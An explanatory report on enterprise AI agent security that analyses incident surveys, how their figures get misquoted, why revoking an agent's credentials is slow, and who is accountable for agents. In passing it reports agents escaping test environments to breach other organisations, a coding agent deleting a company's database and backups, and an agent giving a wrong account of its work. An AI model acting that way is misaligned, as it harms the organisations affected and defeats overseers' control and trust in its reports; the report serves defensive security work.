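Here $\sigma$ is the typical error of one survey, $n$ is the number of surveys and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose a typical survey is off by 10 points. With seven surveys and unrelated errors ($\rho = 0$), the average would typically be off by 3.8 points. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be off by 7.6 points, and adding more surveys of the same kind could not bring that below 7.1.

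Some of the agreement is also a coincidence. EMA and CSA both reported 65%, but most of EMA's cases were near-misses, while all of CSA's apparently had a material effect. The surveys measured different things, so the matching figures don't confirm each other.

The figures also cluster less tightly once other surveys are included. IRONSCALES (2026), an email security company, reported that 77% of organisations had had incidents related to agents. Harness found that 87% of engineering teams had had an "agent-related security event", according to Kelly. Economist Enterprise (2026), with support from the data security company Rubrik, found the highest rate, with 98% of organisations having experienced a "disruptive agent-related incident". So many organisations said yes that the question is of little use for telling safe ones from unsafe ones.

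Some surveys with low results may also have gone unpublished. A security vendor whose survey found incidents at 10% of organisations would have less reason to publicise it. There is no direct evidence that any of these sponsors held back a result, but nobody keeps a register of such surveys, so outsiders can't check.

The surveys are more useful for comparing their own respondents with each other, because an error that affects everyone equally matters less. In VentureBeat's survey, 47 of the 74 organisations where some agents shared credentials (63.5%) had an incident or near-miss, compared with 9 of the 22 where every agent had its own identity (40.9%). VentureBeat suggests that this difference of nearly 23 points is significant. It could just about be due to chance, because even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 23 points.

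### How the figures change in retelling

Websites often misattribute or distort survey figures when they repeat them. In July 2026, nocode.tech's *54% of Enterprises Have Already Had an AI Agent Security Incident* repeated VentureBeat's 54% figure and its split into 18% and 36%, but credited them to a Gravitee survey of "over 900 executives and technical practitioners". The article also describes what the confirmed incidents involved, such as leaked personal data, but VentureBeat's report gives no such breakdown.

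This mistake has become more misleading since November, because Gravitee now does have a survey of 900 people, with a result of 52%. A reader of the July article could easily take its 54% for an earlier wave and conclude that the incident rate Gravitee reports had barely changed, when it was 88% in the first wave. AInauten's *The agent security gap* credits the 54% correctly and warns readers not to generalize from a survey of 107 firms to the whole market.

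Gravitee's 88% incident rate has also been credited to the wrong source. The web address of a Claw Times article attributes it to a "VentureBeat survey", apparently because VentureBeat had written about Gravitee's first wave. Three unrelated surveys, from Gravitee, AvePoint and ServiceNow, now share the headline figure of 88%, which makes such mix-ups more likely.

In other cases the source is right but the meaning has changed:

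- **Incidents became scope violations.** nocode.tech writes that 47% of organisations had an agent exceed its scope, according to CSA. The 47% is CSA's figure for security incidents, and the one for exceeded permissions is 53%.
- **Agents became AI in general.** Mitchell (2026), in *Most firms hit by AI security incidents, study finds*, describes AvePoint's 88.4% as the share with any "AI-related" incident. That can't be right, because AvePoint found breaches related to generative AI alone at 89.5% of organisations.
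- **A share of everyone became a share of some.** IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* applies EMA's 29% only to the 65% that had an out-of-scope action. This would reduce the share with measurable damage to 19%. TechInformed adds that just over a third of respondents knew of no such action and 1% were unsure. Together with the 29% and the 36%, those groups make up the whole sample, so the 29% refers to everyone.

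People can make all of these errors in good faith, because "incident", "breach", "event" and "scope violation" sound interchangeable in a headline, and most readers never see the original survey question.

### What the official UK survey measures

The UK government, which has no product to promote, uses random sampling for its Cyber Security Breaches Survey. Fieldwork for the 2025/2026 edition ran from August to December 2025, according to DSIT's technical report. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* assessed the survey against the official code of practice for statistics, an outside check that vendor polls lack, and praised how its producers engage with users.

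In Solicitors Journal's *Cyber security breaches affecting UK businesses*, 43% of businesses, or about 612,000, reported a cyber breach or attack of any kind. At first sight this makes Gravitee's figure look implausible, since 52% of organisations could hardly have had an incident with an agent if only 43% had any cyber incident.

But the two surveys cover different kinds of organisation. If 612,000 businesses are 43% of the total, the government's figure represents about 1.4 million businesses. Gravitee estimated that the UK had 8,250 businesses with 250 or more staff, or about 0.6% of that total. Most of the businesses in the government's figure are therefore small, and many probably had no agents. The surveys also cover different periods. Someone who answered the government's survey in August 2025 was describing a year that began in August 2024, more than two years before Gravitee's fieldwork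 in October 2026.

Most of the 43% comes from phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to hand over information or open a harmful file. Phishing affected 38% of businesses, according to Business Chief's *Cyber Breaches Survey*, so at most about 5% had another kind of breach or attack without any phishing. An agent may have read some of the phishing emails, but the headline figures don't separate those from emails that reached a person.

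*Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* (2026), a summary for businesses in Northern Ireland, reports that only 24% had security measures to manage the risks of AI. The figure seems to refer to businesses that were using or considering AI, since a commentator in Business Chief describes three in four businesses "exploring AI" without a security framework. This supports Gravitee's broader argument that controls are lagging behind adoption, but it does not give an incident rate for agents, and a business without such measures may not have had an incident.

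An official survey also depends on what respondents notice and how they classify it. If the kettle shop's agent deleted its order records by mistake, the owner might consider this a software fault and answer no to a question about breaches and attacks.

### Breach investigations and public databases

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report uses cases instead of a questionnaire. The telecommunications company combines its own investigations with cases from other organisations and classifies each by who caused it, what they did and what they affected. The report counts an event as a breach only if someone confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. Under that rule, the two hours of open access at Meta would be a security incident but not a breach, unless an investigation found that someone had seen the data.

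Such cases are better evidence than answers to an online survey, but they measure something different. Verizon can calculate what share of known breaches had a particular cause, whereas Gravitee estimates what share of organisations had an incident. Even if agents caused 5% of all breaches, the number of organisations affected would still be unknown. Agents can also be hard to spot in case records. If a thief uses an agent's key, an investigator may record only a stolen credential, and if an agent deletes a database, the investigator may record an error by the employee who was running it.

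Public databases can record the agent's role in more detail, but they include only cases that became public. The AI Incident Database collects reports of individual cases, and the OECD's monitor uses news articles. Cyera's collection of 344 verified cases is more specific to agents.

That number is far smaller than the survey results imply. If 52% of the 85,250 large US and UK businesses in Gravitee's estimate had an incident in one year, about 44,000 businesses were affected. Cyera's entire collection, which covers almost three years and the whole world, would equal less than 1% of that. At VentureBeat's rate of 18% for confirmed incidents, about 15,000 businesses would be affected, and the collection would equal about 2% of them. Under either rate, the public record is too incomplete to show which is closer to the truth.

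Public cases are also unusual. Some of the most serious are known because AI developers disclosed them. According to ITPro, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped their test environments and breached other organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then reported similar cases. A technology leader at Hugging Face could truthfully tell Gravitee that the company had had an AI agent incident, even though the agent belonged to OpenAI.

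The OECD monitor's counts can also include vendor surveys such as SailPoint's, sometimes more than once. A rise in the total could therefore partly reflect more press coverage of surveys like Gravitee's.

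## Why can so few firms cut off an agent within an hour?

Only 6% of respondents to Gravitee's October survey can revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. The release doesn't explain why, but there are two likely reasons. Only 17% give each agent its own identity, so at least some agents at the other organisations probably share an account or key with people or other programs. Also, many of agents' tokens stay valid for about an hour, even if someone disables the account behind them.

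Of the survey's respondents, 58% have revoked an agent's access during a live incident, but only 6% can do so within an hour. If both figures describe all 900 respondents, at least 52% (58 minus 6) have needed to cut off an agent and can't do it within an hour, which is more than half of all those who can't. The share who had an incident in the past year is also 52%, but this is a coincidence.

According to the release, organisations also enforce a policy on an average of 51% of their agents. This could mean that most organisations cover about half of their agents, or that half cover all of them and the rest cover none. In telecommunications, 21% of organisations have a documented process to pause or revoke an agent. The release doesn't give this figure for other sectors, so Gravitee may have chosen the sector with the lowest one.

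The 6% reflects what senior leaders believe their organisations can do, and Gravitee does not mention timing any shutdowns. The other 94% could need two hours or two weeks. The answers also depend on how leaders interpret "revoke access". A leader might answer yes if it means disabling one login but no if it means revoking every key the agent has ever received.

Separate identities don't seem to be enough by themselves. Only 6% of firms can cut off an agent within an hour, while 17% give each agent its own identity. Even if all of the 6% are among the 17%, about two-thirds of the 17% still can't cut off an agent in time.

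### What it takes to cut off an agent

A complete shutdown has six steps:

1. Find the agent that is causing the problem and where it runs.
2. List every credential it can use.
3. Disable each credential in the system that accepts it.
4. End open sessions, the connections that a system keeps open after a login.
5. Stop tasks that the agent has scheduled or passed to other agents.
6. Check that nothing still runs, for example by watching the logs for new requests.

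Many organisations would struggle with the first step, knowing which agents they have. In a survey for Strata Identity, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that only 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports that 23% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders surveyed by Rubrik had full visibility of their agents, and Rubrik's researchers suspected that even this figure was too high. Agents are also only a small share of all software accounts. In *Identity security for AI agents*, an article on a conference held by the identity security vendor SailPoint, Anthony (2026) relays an estimate of 109 machine identities for every human one.

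The second step is difficult because credentials end up in many places. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about agent identity, warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. An engineer might find the key in an agent's settings but miss another that the agent found while working.

Disabling an agent's credentials may not stop work the agent has already passed to other agents. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* describes data from the security company Arrakis, which found agents that passed tasks to other agents running under their own credentials. The first agent receives the results but never the second agent's permissions. If an engineer disables the first agent's login, the second agent's still works.

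Stopping the agent's program is often quicker, and an organisation that can do this should usually do it first. But this doesn't stop a thief who has copied the agent's key, or cancel tasks that other agents have already accepted. Some systems also restart a stopped program automatically. If a supplier runs the agent, the customer may not be able to stop it at all.

### Why a token can keep working after its owner is disabled

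A static key is a fixed string of characters that works until someone withdraws it. In the Strata survey, 44% of organisations used or planned to use static API keys for their agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. NIST objects that a static key does not prove who is using it and usually gives access to the whole API, even if the agent needs only one part.

Disabling a static key can be quick if the service checks its list of valid keys at every request. The main difficulty is that other programs may use the same key. Sharing a service account, which is an account for software instead of a person, causes the same problem. The logs show the account but not which program used it, and disabling the account stops every program that uses it. NIST adds that many people give an agent their own login. Cutting off the agent then locks out the employee too, at least until the employee has a new password.

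Short-lived tokens work differently. The OAuth server that issues them, called the authorisation server, gives the agent an access token to present to other services, and often a refresh token for getting the next access token. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, describe two designs for the access token:

- The token can be a reference to permissions stored on the authorisation server. The service has to check with that server at every request, so a revoked token fails the next time the agent uses it.
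- The token can be self-contained. It lists the agent's permissions and an expiry time, with a digital signature that proves where it came from. The service checks the signature itself and doesn't need to contact the authorisation server.

The self-contained design is faster and works even if the authorisation server is briefly down. But if an administrator disables the agent's account, the token's signature and expiry time don't change, so the service keeps accepting it. AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, a guideline for research networks, says this is why the OAuth revocation standard doesn't necessarily apply to signed tokens.

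Microsoft's access tokens last one hour by default. In Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, deleting an account may not take effect for up to an hour, according to Microsoft's documentation. Wong (2025), a product manager at Microsoft, says access can also continue after a password change.

The one-hour limit in Gravitee's survey is therefore a hard one for organisations that rely on such tokens. If an engineer needs 40 minutes to find the agent and disable its account, access will end within the hour only if the current token has 20 minutes or less left. If the agent renews its token every hour, the chance of this is one in three:

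$$P(\text{access ends within the hour}) = \frac{60 - 40}{60} \approx 0.33$$

An engineer who disables the account after ten minutes has a five-in-six chance of cutting off the agent within the hour. The chance is lower if the agent has several tokens that expire at different times, because all of them have to expire.

The OAuth standard allows this delay because it requires authorisation servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. A server that can revoke only refresh tokens can stop an agent from getting a new access token, but the current one remains valid until it expires. The problem is much older than AI agents and also affects people's accounts. According to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*, a draft NIST report calls weaknesses in how organisations protect, check and revoke tokens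 a serious risk to US federal systems and cloud services.

### A shutdown at the kettle shop

At 14:00 one afternoon, a manager at the kettle shop notices that the refund agent is approving refunds for kettles nobody has returned, at a rate of about 20 an hour and £40 each. The agent has three ways into other systems:

- It changes orders with a database key that the website's checkout and the warehouse program also use.
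- It fetches customers' photos of broken kettles from cloud storage with a self-contained token that lasts for an hour.
- It passes approved refunds to a payments agent, which has its own login at the payment company.

The shop doesn't know whether the agent has malfunctioned or someone has stolen its credentials, so stopping its program isn't enough. The table compares shutting the agent down when credentials are shared with shutting it down when each agent has its own identity and sends its requests through a central gateway. The times are invented.

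| Step | Shared credentials | Agent identity and gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Find the agent | 14:30 | 14:05 |
| End access to cloud storage | 15:20 | 14:06 |
| End access to the database | 15:30 | 14:06 |
| Stop the refunds it passed on | 15:45 | 14:10 |
| Confirm that nothing still runs | 16:00 | 14:20 |

When the three programs share a key, the database log shows only that key, so an engineer has to compare the log with all three programs' records to find out which one used it. She identifies the refund agent at 14:30 and disables its cloud account at 14:35. But the agent renewed its token at 14:20, and that token still gives access to the photo storage until 15:20.

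She could disable the database key immediately too, but this would stop the checkout and the warehouse program. Instead she gives each of them a new key, tests both, and disables the old one at 15:30. Meanwhile, the payments agent is still paying the refunds on its list. Nobody thinks of it until the finance team asks at 15:40 why money is still going out. The engineer disables its login at 15:45, which also delays refunds for customers who really did return a kettle. After 15 minutes with no suspicious requests, she considers the agent shut down, a process that has taken two hours.

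Waiting to disable the database key may have been reasonable. If the checkout takes 60 orders an hour at £40 each, disabling the key at 14:35 would have interrupted £2,200 of sales before the new keys were ready at 15:30. In those 55 minutes the agent could approve about £730 of false refunds. The shop's profit on the interrupted sales is much less than £2,200, and some customers would come back later, so the two losses may be similar. Leaving the key active for those 55 minutes would be much harder to justify if the agent were sending customer records to an outsider.

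NHIMG, a trade site about software identities, warns that revoking a token used in several systems can interrupt their work and still leave other copies active, so the shutdown may be incomplete. Staff may also hesitate, even in an emergency, if their organisation doesn't know where a token is used and can't predict what will stop when they disable it.

In the second version, the gateway holds the database key and adds it to approved requests, so the agent never has it. The cloud storage accepts only requests that come through the gateway. The engineer identifies the refund agent from the gateway's log and blocks that one identity at 14:06. The cloud token is still valid, but requests that carry it can no longer reach the storage. The checkout and the warehouse program keep working.

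The payments agent also needs a separate step. It records which agent sent each refund request, so the engineer can cancel the refund agent's requests and leave the genuine ones alone. By 14:20 the log shows only blocked attempts.

Blocking the agent at the gateway is faster, but it works only if the agent has no other way in. If a developer copied the database key into the agent's settings to fix a fault, the agent could still use that copy to reach the database. Revoking access also can't recover money already paid out. In Rubrik's survey, 88% of respondents said they couldn't undo agents' actions without disrupting their systems, IDM reports.

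### Unused agents with working access

Organisations often leave agents connected after they stop needing them, even though these should be the easiest to cut off because there is no work to interrupt. Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days, but they still had their credentials and connections, according to Help Net Security.

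Some of these agents were still in use. An agent that prepares a quarterly report, for example, runs about every 90 days, so it can look inactive after 60. The 180-day figure is a better guide to how many agents organisations have forgotten, although it could still include a few that run once a year.

Arrakis also found ways an unused agent could become dangerous. About a quarter of the dormant agents had an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts the agent when it receives a message and doesn't check who sent it. An outsider who learned the address could start the agent, which would then run with whatever access it still had. Of all the agents in the study, 19% had non-expiring keys or tokens in their settings.

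These figures have an advantage over Gravitee's because Arrakis recorded when agents last ran instead of asking executives. But they cover only Arrakis's customers, and Arrakis sells protection for agents. They are also shares of agents rather than firms, so one large customer with many old agents could skew them heavily. They don't show how long revoking any of these agents would take.

Tal Baron, chief executive of Arrakis, says that nobody removes unused agents because "in most companies nobody owns it". The data can't confirm this explanation, but it fits Gravitee's finding that few organisations name someone accountable for their agents.

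### Agent identities and narrower access

The most detailed recent proposal for agent identity is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Its six authors work for companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and the identity company Okta. The draft mostly combines existing standards.

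Under the proposal, each agent has exactly one identifier, which stays the same while the identity exists, and a credential cryptographically tied to it. With the stronger forms of credential, the agent proves that it holds a secret key without sending the key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. A provisioning system checks facts such as where the agent runs and what software it contains, then issues a short-lived credential. The draft calls static API keys an "antipattern", a common practice that causes more trouble than it solves.

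The draft also forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials. Instead, the software around the model adds them to requests, as it did for the kettle shop's refund agent. A prompt injection can still make the agent misuse its access, but it can't make the model reveal a key it has never received.

Organisations can't always follow this advice, because some older systems accept only a fixed key or a password. The draft allows an agent to exchange its main credential for a second one that the older system accepts. If that second credential is a long-lived key, someone has to record and revoke it separately.

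Agents on employees' own computers are another difficulty. NIST describes companies that install agents locally and let them use the employee's account, which is convenient for work such as programming. The agent then looks like the employee to every other system, and the company can't easily keep a central list of such agents. NIST recommends running these agents in a restricted environment. It says work on suitable credentials for agents that consumers bring to a company's website is still at an early stage.

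Least privilege limits the damage an agent can do before someone cuts it off, though it doesn't make revocation faster. It can also shorten the list of credentials to disable. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that allows much more specific permissions. With it, the refund agent could ask for permission to refund one particular order up to £40, rather than to issue refunds in general. Kasselman and colleagues also recommend transaction tokens, which are tied to a single transaction, so someone who stole one could not use it for a larger refund or another order.

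It is hard to decide in advance what permissions an agent will need. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and leave the question open. If permissions are too narrow, an agent will often fail at legitimate tasks, which gives its developers a reason to widen them. NIST also warns that a tightly restricted agent may still find a forgotten credential and use it to get more access.

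### Shorter tokens and central checks

Kasselman and colleagues present short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. If a token lasts five minutes, an engineer only has to block its renewal, and access ends after two and a half minutes on average. With a one-hour token, the average wait is 30 minutes.

However, shorter token lifetimes mean more traffic. A thousand agents that renew their tokens hourly send the authorisation server 1,000 requests an hour, and with five-minute tokens they send 12,000. A server can normally handle this, but if it fails, every agent that depends on it will lose access within five minutes. Short lifetimes also don't solve the problem of dormant agents, because one that is still enabled can get a new token whenever someone starts it.

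Even cutting off an agent within five minutes can be too slow. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database and its backups in nine seconds, too quickly for any revocation process that relies on a person noticing the problem. Preventing such damage requires policy enforcement, which Gravitee's figures suggest is missing for almost half of the average organisation's agents.

A gateway is a convenient place for this check because it is outside the agent and can stop a single forbidden action or every request from a blocked agent. To cut off a compromised token before it expires, NHIMG recommends a gateway rule, a list of revoked tokens or a check with the authorisation server. An organisation can build the checks into its existing systems instead of buying a gateway from a company such as Gravitee.

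Gateways have limits too. Someone has to route every agent through the gateway, including any that a department bought without telling anyone. If the gateway fails, it may stop all the agents behind it. Its rules also need to be specific. A rule that permits refunds up to £50 would not have stopped the kettle shop's false £40 refunds, but a limit on the number of refunds per hour might have.

Firms can also ask a person to approve each risky action. NIST cautions against relying on this too much, because people who get constant requests start approving them without thinking. Kasselman and colleagues add that clicking "yes" in the agent's own interface should not count as authorisation. Their draft requires the authorisation server to make the final decision.

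### Standards for revoking access

The OAuth revocation standard is hard for a security team to use in an emergency. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed it for cases such as a user logging out or removing an app. The authorisation server accepts a revocation request only from the program that received the token, so a security team would need the rogue agent's own login details to make one. The server may also withdraw tokens for security reasons, but the standard does not define how a security team can ask it to.

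*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes letting a tool for managing security incidents send one request to an authorisation server to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login. The proposal is an individual draft, not yet a standard. It also doesn't remove the problem with self-contained tokens, because news of the revocation still has to reach the services that accept them.

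Shared security signals address that problem. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines standard messages that one system can send to another when something about an account changes. One message reports a revoked session, and another reports a new, changed or withdrawn credential. The profile covers "robotic users" as well as people. The OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body for digital identity, approved it in September 2025 as one of three specifications for sharing security events.

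Microsoft had already built a system on the same idea. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that Microsoft's identity service and the services that accept its tokens exchange such events almost immediately, so access can end before a token expires. Microsoft released a preview in 2020 and made the system generally available in 2022. Azure DevOps, with its delay of up to an hour, began supporting it in 2025, according to Wong.

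The feature is more limited for software accounts. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that a disabled or deleted software account can lose access to Microsoft Graph, an API for data in Microsoft's cloud services, within minutes instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes. But this works only for supported accounts whose developers have requested the feature, and it has licensing limits. Without that request, an agent would keep its access until its token expired.

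Signals like these would have helped the kettle shop with only one of its three problems. If the cloud storage had subscribed to them, the agent's access to customers' photos could have ended at about 14:35 instead of 15:20. The shared database key and the payments agent's login would still have worked.

The standards also leave much to the companies that use them. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's list of credential types includes passwords, certificates and several kinds of security key used by people, but not API keys, which companies have to agree among themselves to add. Kasselman and colleagues' draft makes subscribing to signals optional. A system that receives a revocation has to enforce it "without undue delay", but the draft sets no limit in minutes. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features so that different companies' products can exchange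 signals, but doesn't require every product to support every type of event it covers.

Standards specifically for agents are still at an early stage. By September 2026, an IETF working group on software identities had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with its own draft. In February, Booth and colleagues asked industry how organisations should issue, update and revoke keys for agents, and suggested an existing standard, SCIM, as one way to withdraw an agent's identity from many systems. Their paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

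NIST plans to follow this with a practice guide containing working examples built from commercial products. So far its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources, according to the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page now uses "SI" (for "Super Intelligence") in place of "AI". The project will begin with agents inside a single organisation and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

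## Who answers for what an agent did?

A customer who loses money because of a company's agent can usually hold the company responsible, but it is often unclear who inside the company answers for the agent. In the October survey, Gravitee found that fewer than one in ten organisations had a named person formally accountable for what their agents do. The April figure was 7%, so any rise since then was less than three percentage points.

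Even the few organisations that had named someone responsible didn't agree on whose job it was. In June, Gravitee reported that some chose the CIO (chief information officer) and others the CDO or the CPO, abbreviations that can each stand for several jobs. 1Password asked its respondents who is held accountable when an agent causes harm. The two most common answers got only 24% and 19%, according to Help Net Security, and 65% thought someone else should be accountable. Five percent said the agent itself was accountable.

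Gravitee also reported that, after revoking an agent's access during an incident, only 25% of organisations held a named person responsible and 17% changed nothing. If the 25% refers to the 522 respondents who had revoked access, it is about 131 respondents. Fewer than 90 of the 900 respondents had a formally accountable person, so at least 41 organisations would have held someone responsible whom they had not formally named. If Gravitee asked about revocation only when a respondent reported an incident in the past year, the 25% would be about 68 respondents, and this conclusion would not follow.

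Gravitee presents these two figures under the heading "Incidents are real, and consequences are rare". The second fits poorly, since it implies that most organisations did change something. Holding nobody responsible is also not always a failure. Many engineering teams deliberately review accidents without blame so that people will report their mistakes. A shop that replaces a shared key and adds a refund limit has learned more from an incident than one that only reprimands an employee.

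### What a usable record contains

Nobody can answer for an agent's action without knowing what the agent did. In Gravitee's survey, one in eight organisations can fully reconstruct an agent's actions from 30 days earlier, and in the public sector only 8.8% can. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) covers a different survey, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 84% claimed to see how AI systems access data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. Gravitee's figure may be lower because it depends on keeping records for 30 days, and an organisation that can see every action today could delete the log next week.

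A usable record covers five things:

- which agent acted
- on whose instruction it acted
- what permission it had at the time
- which tools it used, and with what details
- what happened as a result

The first is complicated because the kettle shop might run ten copies of its refund agent on a busy day. A proposed standard by Sharif would give each running copy a separate identity, even if they all use the same software. Sharif also defines the "principal" as the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and bases accountability on the principal's handover of a task to the agent. When a customer asks for a refund, the shop is the principal because it authorised the agent to pay.

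The record needs to show when the permission applied. If the shop lowered its refund limit from £500 to £50 last week, a £400 payment from last month would look like a violation under today's settings, even though it was allowed at the time. The record of the result should come from the system that made the change, because an agent's own account can be wrong, as Lemkin found with Replit's agent.

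Running the agent again can't recreate a missing record, because the model may answer the same message differently, and its supplier may have replaced it. Someone therefore has to store the text the agent read, its instructions and its requests. That text can include addresses, complaints and medical details, so a complete record is also a new collection of sensitive data that someone could steal. An organisation has to restrict who can read it and decide when to delete it.

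Without such records, even a simple fault can take a long time to trace. One network administrator told 1Password about a major outage caused by an agent using an expired credential. Finding the cause "took forever" because the company had almost no audit trail for its non-human accounts.

Outsiders usually learn even less. The security company Manifold collected 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like* (2026). Some operators may have known the cause and kept it private, so the figures don't show how many had poor records.

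### One refund through three agents

Suppose the kettle shop uses three agents. A service agent talks to customers, a refund agent checks their orders, and a payments agent sends the money. A customer reports a broken £40 kettle, and the shop pays her £400. The finance team notices a month later and asks which agent added the extra zero.

The table compares two possible logs for the shop. In the first, all three agents share an account called "shop-agents". In the second, each agent has its own identity and attaches a case number to everything it does.

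| Time | What happened | Shared account | Separate identities and a case number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | The service agent passes on the request for £40 | No entry | Service agent to refund agent, case 7152, £40, customer's message attached |
| 10:03 | The refund agent looks up the order | "shop-agents" read an order | Refund agent read the order, case 7152, £40 |
| 10:03 | The refund agent asks for a payment of £400 | No entry | Refund agent to payments agent, case 7152, £400 |
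| 10:04 | The payments agent sends the money | "shop-agents" paid £400 | Payments agent paid £400 at the refund agent's request, case 7152 |

With the shared account, the record stops at the first handover. The order database and the payment company each log what they receive, but not the messages between agents. The finance team can prove that £400 left the shop, but can't tell whether the service agent passed on the wrong amount, the refund agent changed it or the payments agent misread it. Someone could also have stolen the key and bypassed all three agents.

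In the second log, the amount changes when the refund agent requests payment. Separate identities alone might not have revealed this. If the refund agent looked up 12 orders that minute and the payments agent sent 12 refunds, the team would still need the case number to match each refund to its order.

Even this log doesn't show why the refund agent wrote 400, and perhaps nobody will find out. But the shop can use it to identify which agent to fix. The log also raises the question of who should have set a limit on the payments agent, though no log can show this if the shop never gave anyone that job.

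Longer chains have more places for the record to break. If each agent's part of the record has a 90% chance of surviving for a month, independently of the others, the chance of a complete record for a chain of three is:

$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73$$

For a chain of ten agents, it would be 35%. In practice the parts are not independent, because a company that deletes one agent's log after a week probably deletes the other agents' logs too.

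The difficulty grows when the chain extends beyond the organisation, and 40% of Gravitee's respondents connect to other organisations' agents. If the payments agent belonged to the payment company, the shop would see only its own request and the reply, and would have to trust the company's account of everything in between. In *Agent Accountability Composition*, an individual draft and not a standard, Mih and Sato (2026) argue that when nobody can supervise agents as they act, trust has to rest on evidence that others can check afterwards without trusting the operator. For example, the payment company's agent could return a digitally signed receipt stating the amount it was asked to pay.

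Only 27% of respondents define who is accountable across such a chain. That is nearly three times the share with a named accountable person, so many organisations must have settled the question some other way. A contract might make the payment company liable for any amount it gets wrong, or the shop might make a department responsible. But the 27% may be a share of only those respondents who connect to outside agents. That would be about 97 people, or 11% of the sample, which is close to the share with a named accountable person.

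### Gravitee's six principles

The November release names the six principles of Gravitee's Agent Accountability Framework but doesn't define them. It gives their purpose, which is to let an organisation establish what acted, on whose authority, within what limits and how to stop it. The meanings in the table are inferred from that purpose.

| Principle | Probable meaning for the refund agent | What the shop needs |
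|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent has its own account | Technology |
| Sponsor | A named manager answers for it | A decision |
| Role | It handles refunds and nothing else | A decision |
| Authority | It may pay up to £50 without approval | A decision, and technology to enforce it |
| Oversight | Someone reviews unusual refunds | Staff, and records for them to review |
| Recourse | Staff can stop it when it goes wrong | Technology, and someone allowed to use it |

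"Recourse" could also mean that customers can get a mistake corrected, which is the usual meaning in consumer protection. A shop might provide recourse in only one of these senses.

Gravitee's conclusion that most organisations fall short on at least one principle understates its results. Only 17% give each agent an identity, so at least 83% fail the first principle. If a sponsor has to be a named, formally accountable person, more than nine in ten fail the second.

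Blundell sees this as an accountability gap, not a technology gap. The best argument for that view is that organisations chose to launch agents before they had the controls. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio explains that organisations find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt useful work. They plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". A better product wouldn't fix this unless someone was responsible for installing it.

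The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found a similar pattern among the firms it regulates. Some had launched AI tools before deciding how to govern them, and had no clear way to raise problems when risks emerged. Adding governance later left gaps in accountability, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. This evidence is stronger than Gravitee's survey because the FCA drew partly on its supervision of firms, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

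But naming a person doesn't create a log or a way to stop an agent. Suppose the shop had appointed its head of customer service as the refund agent's sponsor the day before the £400 payment. Because the agents shared an account, she still couldn't have found out which one made the mistake. In the shutdown described earlier, she would still have waited two hours. Her appointment would have helped only if it had given her the power to delay the launch until the engineers had separated the accounts, and a budget for that work. In that case, the technology gap is a later stage of the accountability gap.

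Too much procedure can also leave more agents without an owner. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes Amazon Web Services' interviews with 154 executives. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. An organisation that requires six signatures for every agent could end up with a growing number of agents missing from its register.

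### When the accountable person has no control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how someone responsible for a machine they barely control can end up taking the blame when it fails. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human protects the technological system and its makers.

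One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft while trying to control it. Accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish argues that automation also contributed, because it left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

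An agent's sponsor could end up in a similar position. Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for each agent identity in its system. The sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides, for example, whether to keep it, but has no technical administrative access. A separate owner manages the agent's settings and credentials. This division is sensible, since a sales manager shouldn't edit credentials. It becomes unfair if the agent starts sending out customer records overnight, the sponsor can't reach the owner, and the company later asks the sponsor why nobody stopped it.

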